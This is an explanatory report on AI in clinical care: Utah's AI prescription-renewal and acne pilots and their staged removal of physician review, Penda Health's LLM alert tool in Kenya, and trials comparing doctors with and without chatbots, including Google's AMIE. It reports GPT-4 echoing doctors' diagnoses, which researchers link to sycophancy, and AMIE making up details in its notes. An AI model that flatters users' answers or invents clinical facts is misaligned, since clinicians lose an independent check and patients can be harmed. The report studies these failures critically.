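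*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) covers 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The deep-learning program's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who read the same photographs, and specificity was about 95% for both. But the clinics referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons including ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as retinopathy. New screening programmes in countries with few eye specialists have to plan for all of these referrals.

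### What Utah allowed Doctronic to do

Renewing a prescription differs from diagnosing a disease because a clinician has already identified the patient's condition and chosen a drug. The remaining decision is whether the patient should continue taking it. On January 6, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first American state programme to let an AI system take part in that decision. Doctronic, a health technology company, may use its system to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a dose.

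The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title still calls it a draft. The 192 medicines it lists include vitamins and hay fever tablets, but also antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes drugs and anticoagulants such as apixaban, which can cause dangerous bleeding. It excludes controlled substances. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed butalbital (a sedative in some headache tablets) and flecainide (a drug for irregular heartbeat).

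A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The program checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit the program's clinical guidelines, the program sends the renewal to a pharmacy.

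The program must pass the case to a physician when:

- the records show a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule;
- the patient's answers conflict or fall outside the guidelines;
- the case is more complex than the agreed limits allow;
- the patient may have a complication from the drug.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of the company's physicians.

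### Removing the reviewer in stages

Utah waived physician review in stages. A second company, Nolla Health, has a similar schedule for a pilot that does involve diagnosis. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Nolla's app, which launched in September 2026, assesses acne in adults and prescribes creams and other topical treatments, but not for severe cases.

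| Physician's role | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews every prescription before it goes out | First 250 in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month | Weekly sample |

Doctronic's first stage originally covered 250 patients. The state later tightened this to 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, and the company also needs the state's approval to move to the next stage. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If these are the groups, physicians must check 2,250 renewals in advance before the program can act alone on the whole list. Under the original rule, 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets could have allowed unreviewed renewals of anticoagulants.

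Doctronic, not the state, bears the insurance risk. The 2025 agreement does not list insurance among Doctronic's obligations, but the state's published answers say that participants must either insure themselves or hold malpractice cover that includes AI. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The agreement leaves patients' legal remedies in place, but Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, which may make those remedies hard to use.

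Every renewal also carries the name of a licensed physician, including those that no physician has seen. The state describes this physician as an accountable practitioner whose licensing standards are "untouched". But in the agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct rules against a physician merely for being the named prescriber of the program's renewals. The name on a prescription is therefore weak evidence that anyone confirmed it.

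### What the pilot has reported

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to make the program misbehave had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it planned to measure most outcomes in later stages.

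In a letter of April 20, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that the board had heard about the agreement only after the fact (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state kept the pilot running and set up a joint working group with the board.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when physicians still had to approve every renewal. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two approved. Doctronic has cited the 97% figure publicly, but it favors the program because a second review could turn a disagreement into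 an agreement but never the reverse. The 91% figure may slightly understate the program's performance, because physicians also disagree among themselves. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the program about as often as they agreed with each other.

Both figures come from the company's own physicians, who judged each case on the information the program had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a fainting spell, the program and the physician would probably make the same mistake and count as agreeing. IDx-DR's trial avoided this problem by comparing IDx-DR's results with better images of the same eyes.

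The program sent the other 28% of cases to physicians, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save physicians' time, but it would also change the program's error rate, and the agreement figures collected beforehand would no longer apply.

By the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them, according to company data that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarises. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the program and raised a safety concern. At most 2,317 renewals were reviewed, so this happened in at least one in 180 of them. Doctronic reports no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its figures for the state.

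### Whether the review can safely go

The argument for leaving out the clinician is strongest when patients would otherwise not be examined. IDx-DR misses about one case in eight, but every case goes undetected among patients who never see an eye specialist. Doctronic makes a similar argument in its proposal to the state. All but five of Utah's counties lack primary care physicians in at least some areas, and patients who run out of a drug may stop taking it. The argument is weaker for patients who already see a doctor regularly and use the machine instead, because an easy renewal may replace a useful appointment.

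Supporters also point out that the task is narrow. IDx-DR checks only for retinopathy, which is why a trial could measure its errors so precisely. But an ophthalmologist who examines a patient for retinopathy may also notice glaucoma or a tumour. In 2018 the FDA therefore told patients that they still needed complete eye examinations at 40 and 60, and whenever they had symptoms. This advice is sensible, but it depends on patients understanding that a negative result covers only retinopathy.

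Renewals have the same difficulty. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued in a letter about the pilot that a renewal request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. Some of the listed drugs require blood tests, and Nonalgorithmic quotes a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that found no public sign that the program can see the results: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Doctronic had argued in its proposal, written before the pilot began, that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the program's questions may be more thorough than the review they replace. But a doctor's office usually has the patient's record, even if nobody opens it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to health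 records, and the state's slides for the board list stronger record requirements among its changes.

An error rate measured in one group of patients may not hold in another. About 24% of the people in IDx-DR's trial had more than mild retinopathy. If a clinic used the program where only 10% had it, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the share of positive results that were correct would fall from 73% to about 48%, and about half of specialists' referral appointments would be for false alarms. Negative results would become more reliable, with about 1.5% of them wrong instead of 4%, which strengthens the case for leaving them unreviewed. Changes in cameras or in the kinds of patients could also reduce sensitivity, and clinics would detect that only if they kept checking results. Such checking is feasible. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant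 and colleagues, 2025), specialists regraded a sample of about 4,500 patients from more than 600,000 whom Google's program had screened, and found a sensitivity of about 97% for the most severe stages.

Utah has much less evidence. Even if physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule that divides 3 by the number of error-free cases. Nolla's first 100 patients could rule out only rates above 3%, if they too had no serious errors. The state argues that a pilot exists to gather this evidence, that physicians keep reviewing every case for some time after the program starts to act alone, and that the state can end an agreement at any time.

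This defence is weakest in the final stage. Doctronic received about 257 requests a month, so physicians checking a 10% sample would review at most 26 renewals a month. If one renewal in 180 raised the kind of safety concern that two physicians shared in the first nine months, they would find such a case about once every seven months, after the patient had already received the drug.

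## Kenyan clinics where software checks the clinician

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians work first, and software then checks their work for mistakes while the patient is still there. Most of them are clinical officers, who in Kenya complete a three-year diploma and see patients independently. They treat conditions ranging from infants' fevers to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to ask.

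Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. Each time the officer finishes one part of the patient's record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to the LLM without the patient's name. A colour comes back, usually within about three seconds:

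- green, a tick, means that the LLM found no problem;
- yellow, a bell, means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore;
- red, a pop-up, means a possible danger to the patient, and the officer must acknowledge it before going on.

Yellow and red alerts come with a reason and a suggested action, and the officer decides whether to change anything. The LLM reviews the officer's work and the officer reviews the LLM's advice, so the tool corrects a mistake only if the LLM catches it and the officer acts on the advice.

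NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the case of a 4-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. The software showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with a recommendation to check his heart. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

### Designing alerts that clinicians will read

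Clinicians who see too many unhelpful warnings start to dismiss all of them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda tried to avoid it. An early version sent red alerts whenever the notes lacked details of the patient's history that officers in busy clinics rarely write down, so Penda relaxed that threshold. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because an officer can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of the next section before the officer had finished it, which produced another red alert.

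Penda first tried checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Officers also needed the green tick, because without it they waited in case an alert was coming.

Officers still ignored many alerts at first. Penda measured this with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one section was still red when the LLM last checked it. It also ran the tool invisibly for officers without access, so that it could calculate the same rate for them. In the first weeks the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Some alerts had not appeared reliably, and according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), officers often did not know how important the red ones were. Penda then fixed the software, had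 experienced users coach their colleagues, and told officers how their rates compared with other people's. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

This is a large change in behaviour, but the measure is imperfect because the LLM determines whether a visit ends in red. An officer can lower the rate by treating patients better or just by writing notes that the LLM won't flag.

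### The 2025 study with OpenAI

Korom and colleagues compared visits to officers with and without the tool at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose which officers in each clinic would have it. The published total is 39,849 visits, but the paper's counts for the two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. After the first month, which Penda treated as a training period, officers with the tool made fewer errors than those without it: 16% fewer in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

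The published results imply that, with the tool switched on, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors fell from about 57% to 49%, still about half of visits. A checker has far more to correct in these clinics than in breast screening, where nearly all the women are healthy and most readings are right.

When two physicians scored the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, not create one. The tool led officers to write longer notes, which is a more serious concern because a fuller note can make the same care look better. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

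The median visit took 16.4 minutes of the clinician's time with the tool and 13.0 without it. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the tool group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the call.

Penda also reviewed 12 reports of harm or possible harm, including two deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing an officer without the tool. AI Consult, running unseen in the background, had produced several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing an officer who had the tool. Red alerts had recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again. However, this was early in the training period, when alerts did not always appear, and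 nobody knows whether the officer saw them. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable if the tool had been used correctly. They found no case in which its advice caused harm, but in three cases it failed to suggest a safer course.

Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, told TIME that the company probably would not want its clinicians to be completely without the tool. Penda and its partners still tested whether patients were better off with it.

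### The 2026 randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a trial at all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the officer was in.

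Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the tool group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. These figures give an odds ratio of about 1.08, meaning the odds of failure were slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool.

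The two results can point in opposite directions because the groups saw their patients at different clinics. Officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients at the Zimmerman clinic, compared with 401 for officers without it. At the Pipeline clinic they saw 90, compared with 585. Here is an invented example with two clinics, where the tool lowers the failure rate by a fifth at each:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
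|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool looks worse overall because more of its patients went to clinic A, where failures are common in both groups. This is Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic in effect compares patients at the same clinic, which is fairer when the groups are spread so unevenly between clinics.

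The adjusted estimate still does not show that the tool works. Its confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other, a gap larger than the difference in failures.

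NPR describes the result as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, without mentioning that the raw count was higher with the tool. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from an advisory tool. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

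Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms but provides little evidence about rare ones. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave the company computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial.

### Better notes and similar prescriptions

The expert panel also graded the notes of 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the note. All three differences were far too large to attribute to chance.

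Prescribing and the detection of common chronic disease barely differed:

| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever of 38°C or more who got antibiotics | 110 of 145 (76%) | 135 of 170 (79%) |
| Antimalarial prescriptions without a positive test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
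| Those newly diagnosed who started treatment | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Some groups were so small that the trial could have missed a real improvement, but the results show no sign of an improvement as large as the one in the notes.

The LLM cost an average of $0.04 per patient. After adjustment, antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient in the tool group, which would more than cover that cost. However, the researchers made this comparison after the trial, and it was one of several across different types of drug. The $0.04 also excludes the cost of building the tool, connecting it to the records and coaching the staff.

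### A thousand red alerts

The panel then examined 1,000 red alerts and how officers responded to them. It rated the advice safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases (definitely in 49.4% and mostly in 42.4%), neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified.

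This looks like under-reliance, the failure to act on correct advice from a machine. It is the opposite of automation bias, and it leaves mistakes uncorrected after the software has flagged them. Officers rejected 232 alerts outright. The panel rated 918 alerts safe and 82 neutral or unsafe, so between 150 and 232 of the rejected alerts were safe. The wrongful override rate was therefore between 16% and 25%, counting only complete rejections.

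Outright rejections were a minority of the 716 responses that the panel found unjustified. At least 484 came from officers who had followed the advice fully or partly. At most 195 of those followed it fully, so at least 289 followed only part of it. An officer might, for example, add a missing temperature to the notes but leave an unnecessary antibiotic on the prescription. Counting every acknowledged or partly followed alert as a success would hide these incomplete corrections.

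Some of the refusals that the panel called unjustified may have been sensible, though, because safe advice isn't always needed. In the 2025 study, physicians who read the notes found a diagnostic error in only 46% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was red. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. An officer can also see the patient, while the LLM and the panel had only the notes.

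Korom and colleagues point out that an alert can go unheeded because the officer never saw it, did not read it or disagreed with it. Better software helps officers see alerts and shorter text helps get them read, while disagreement may mean that the threshold is wrong or that the officer needs training. The 2026 trial used no incentives to make officers follow the advice, unlike the 2025 rollout, in which coaching halved the "left in red" rate. But pressing officers to obey every red alert would have meant acting on the 42 in every 1,000 that were unsafe, which is why the officer has the final decision.

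A green tick was not reliable confirmation either. In the 2025 study, physicians found diagnostic errors in about 21% of visits where the last diagnosis check was green, and treatment errors in 34% of visits where the last treatment check was green.

An earlier version of AI Consult, which officers had to open with a click, had similar problems. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had asked it for advice. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of these visits. In 362 visits, they kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice. By the review's count, officers acted on 22% of the beneficial advice but fully or partly adopted 58% of the potentially harmful recommendations (67 of 115).

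The two percentages are not quite comparable, though they suggest that officers were worse than chance at telling good advice from bad. When the reviewers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that in most of them the LLM had failed to flag a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer "follows" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan. Part of this result may therefore be inertia, although over-reliance on wrong advice is a real danger. The review also links the neglect of good advice to officers losing trust in the LLM after it recommended tests and drugs that their clinics did not have.

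### Why patients may be no better off after 14 days

Most patients at a primary care clinic recover whether or not their treatment is ideal. Only about 2% of treatments fail, so even a useful tool can prevent few failures. Some of the likely benefits also take longer than two weeks to appear. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, and a child whose heart defect the officer missed may still seem well on day 14.

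Patients' behaviour can also make bad care harder to detect. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients given inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged the visit by whether they got the medicine they wanted. A clinic that stopped giving unnecessary antibiotics might therefore see more dissatisfied patients at first. Penda's officers already had regular audits and feedback, which may have left less room for improvement than in an ordinary public clinic.

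The notes may also have improved more than the care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined each patient and wrote a plan, then revised it after an LLM commented on it. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans without being told which was which. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the LLM's advice reduced that share by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the health workers had changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and said in 95% of cases that the LLM had helped them provide better care.

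For 59 patients, academic physicians who saw only the written records found errors in 16 percentage points fewer of the revised plans than of the originals. The physicians who had examined those patients found a drop of about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had picked these 59 partly because the plans seemed especially harmful, so the size of the gap may not be typical. The academic physicians may have been right, since much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and a physician dealing with today's complaint may undervalue the long-term benefits of treating it. But the gap is a reason for caution about Penda's results, because the experts who praised the notes in both of its studies had not met the patients.

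The health workers in Kano were also poor at telling good advice from bad. They followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plans closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved them further away. This is a *d′* of about 0.1, so they barely distinguished between the two. The figure is approximate because it treats the physician's plan as the right answer and relies on another LLM to classify the recommendations.

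GPT-4o was already behind the best models when the trial began, and several generations of models have since surpassed it. OpenAI reported in July 2025 that its o3 model scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, the company's test of medical conversations. Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice is of little use once the officer has moved on. On written cases in Rwanda, LLMs outscored local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale, according to *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. A newer model might well catch errors that GPT-4o marked green and send fewer needless alerts. It would help less with the alerts that officers already ignore, since more than nine in ten of the red ones the panel reviewed contained safe advice.

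## Doctors diagnosing with a chatbot, compared with the chatbot alone

Penda's LLM checked the work of clinicians who made many errors, but a chatbot may also diagnose better than the doctor who reviews its answers. Several trials have compared doctors who use a chatbot with the chatbot alone, and these trials did not plant errors in the chatbot's advice.

In 2024, Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues published a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it, and about 14 points higher than those with access.

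That gap doesn't prove that doctors saw correct answers and rejected them. The doctors chose what to ask the chatbot, and about a third had never used generative AI. A doctor who asks one narrow question may never see the diagnosis the chatbot would have given if shown the whole case.

### Chatbot first or doctor first

In 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing how the doctor and GPT-4 worked together (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). They wrote detailed instructions for the model and randomly assigned 70 American physicians, nearly all internists, to one of two workflows. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases, the same ones as in 2024.

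In the AI-first workflow, the doctor pasted the case into the GPT-4 chatbot, read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and then answered. This is professional confirmation of a machine's diagnosis. In the doctor-first workflow, the doctor answered using ordinary references such as PubMed and Google, then pasted the case and the answers into the chatbot. The chatbot gave its own analysis, followed by a table of agreements and disagreements with a critique of each diagnosis. The doctor then kept or revised the original answers.

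| | Cases scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor with ordinary references | 146 | 75% |
| Doctor first, then GPT-4 | 146 | 82% |
| GPT-4 first, then doctor | 108 | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 30 | 87% |

(The paper gives GPT-4's own score as 87% in its results and 90% in its abstract.)

Both workflows clearly beat ordinary references, but neither beat GPT-4 alone. The differences from GPT-4 were small and could be due to chance. With only 30 GPT-4 answers to compare, the trial cannot show whether the doctors' review lowered scores by a few points or raised them. The grading may also have slightly lowered GPT-4's score, because graders counted only the first three of its seven next steps and it was not instructed to put the best ones first.

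Graders marked each case out of 19, with 15 points for naming three plausible diagnoses and giving the evidence for and against each, but only 2 for the final diagnosis and 2 for the next steps. The scores are therefore not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. A chatbot can gain points for including details that a doctor would not bother to write down.

On the four points that would affect a patient most directly, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the doctor-first group (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Doctors who answered first also gained from the chatbot's second opinion. Their score on these points rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so the chatbot made their decisions worse in about 8% of cases.

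Everett and colleagues credit the improvement since 2024 to the tailored instructions. They may be right, but only about 8% of their participants were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Because no group in the new trial used the ordinary chatbot, the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the instructions and how much from the participants' greater experience.

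### Anchoring in both directions

Everett and colleagues found that the chatbot showed anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. GPT-4 had instructions to disregard the doctor's answers when forming its own opinion, but its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of doctor-first cases, compared with 3% of matched AI-first cases. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of doctor-first cases and 24% of AI-first cases. The researchers link this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users. A second opinion that copies the first gives the doctor reassurance but no independent check. A clinic could avoid the problem by running the model on the case before giving it the doctor's answer.

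The researchers suspect that doctors in the AI-first group anchored on the chatbot's answers in turn, but they did not measure this. Anchoring would fit that group's better decisions, because staying close to the answers of a chatbot that is usually right raises the average score.

In the transcripts, doctors who had answered first were more likely than the AI-first group to thank or praise the chatbot. A third of them typed nothing beyond the required input, compared with 11% of the AI-first group. All of these silent participants still changed an answer after reading the chatbot's analysis. One doctor in the AI-first group noticed that the chatbot had described a patient as having a fever when the temperature in the case was only 99.6°F (37.6°C).

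A doctor's opinion can also improve a model's diagnosis. Researchers gave five LLMs 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital and asked resident physicians for their own lists of possible diagnoses. The models did better when they received the pooled lists of several residents. When one model received a single resident's list, it sometimes did better and sometimes worse. Pooling probably helps because different doctors make different mistakes, while a model that relies on one doctor's list also picks up that doctor's mistakes.

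### A copilot that listens to the consultation

A written case contains information that a doctor would normally have to ask for. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors from Madrid hold 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The 40 cases were deliberately difficult. In 140 consultations, a copilot listened and displayed possible diagnoses and suggested questions. In the other 120, it ran without showing the doctors its output, and they had no reference tools either.

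Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it. Doctors listed it first in 57.0% of consultations with the copilot and 47.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the copilot.

The copilot's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the assisted consultations, and in 29 of those (57%) the doctor put the same wrong diagnosis first. Doctors who could not see the copilot made the same mistake as it did in 19 of the 47 cases where its main suggestion was wrong (40%), so some shared errors evidently arose because the case misled both, not because of automation bias. The adjusted difference between the groups was 17 percentage points (confidence interval −3 to 37), which is at most suggestive of overreliance.

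Doctors using the copilot put the right diagnosis first in 79 consultations, and in 73 of these they agreed with a correct suggestion. By a rough estimate from these published counts, they corrected the copilot in about 6 of the 51 cases that it got wrong, or 12%. Doctors working without it put the right diagnosis first in about 14 of the 47 cases that it got wrong, or 30%. Seeing a wrong suggestion may therefore have led doctors to miss some diagnoses that they would have made unaided.

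The copilot's main suggestion was right in 89 of the 140 assisted consultations. The doctors put a different diagnosis first in 16 of those 89, a wrongful override rate of 18%. Overall, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 56% of the time, compared with 64% for the copilot's main suggestion. This comparison may favor the copilot because it could apparently rate several suggestions as highly likely at once. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between assisted doctors and the software alone.

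The copilot seemed to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to do slight harm in the easiest quarter, where accuracy fell by 8. Part of this pattern is probably an artefact of how the researchers ranked the cases, which was by how well unassisted doctors had done on them in the same trial. A case on which those doctors were merely unlucky counted as hard, and the assisted group then looked better by comparison. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

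### What physicians changed in AMIE's work

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an LLM-based system that interviews patients by text and proposes diagnoses. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested it with formal sign-off by a physician, using actors as patients in 60 scenarios. AMIE took the history without giving individual advice, then drafted a message to the patient and a clinical note with diagnoses and a plan. An experienced primary care physician read the drafts alongside the transcript, edited them, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

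The reviewers also received drafts from less experienced physicians and from a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without knowing who had written each one. Other physicians then judged whether the edits had improved the list of diagnoses.

| Who took the history and wrote the draft | Leading diagnosis correct | Message approved | Edits improved the diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
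| AMIE | 82% | 93% | 7% |
| Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | 63% | 93% | 17% |
| Less experienced physician | 53% | 80% | 20% |

Reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The reviewers improved the weaker drafts two to three times as often as AMIE's, as one would expect if those drafts contained more errors.

They did make some useful changes to AMIE's drafts. They added tests, urgent referrals and warnings about when to seek help, and consistently corrected details that AMIE had got wrong or made up. In one note, AMIE had missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so it rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Such errors were about as common in the clinicians' notes.

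Some of the edits that lowered the ratings may have been harmless. AMIE's notes were long, and reviewers often shortened them by deleting its reasons for the diagnoses, which may have made the diagnoses look less well supported. Still, Vedadi and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans after editing. The review took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

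Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues then tried AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). Google announced the study's publication in The Lancet in October 2026 (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026). One hundred patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a physician watched on a shared screen. The doctor who later saw the patient received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, but not its treatment plan, and did not have to sign off on anything.

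The watching physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. The preprint describes three occasions when they added or corrected something, including one when AMIE said a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six.

The only evidence of what the treating doctors changed is their own answers to a survey. In 16 of the 60 forms they returned, they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material. In 57% of the other 44, they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Nobody recorded what they would have decided without it, so the study cannot show whether the changes were improvements.

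A panel also rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans against the doctors' for 98 patients, without knowing which were which. Most of the doctors who answered the survey had read AMIE's material, so this was close to comparing AMIE alone with doctors who had AMIE's help. The panel found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but it rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

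AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients and ranked it first for 56%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because for 52 of the 98 patients no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, which often came from a doctor who had received AMIE's list. If the list influenced that doctor, AMIE was partly graded against its own suggestions. But this cannot explain most of the result, because AMIE's accuracy was also high among patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

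### What a doctor can add

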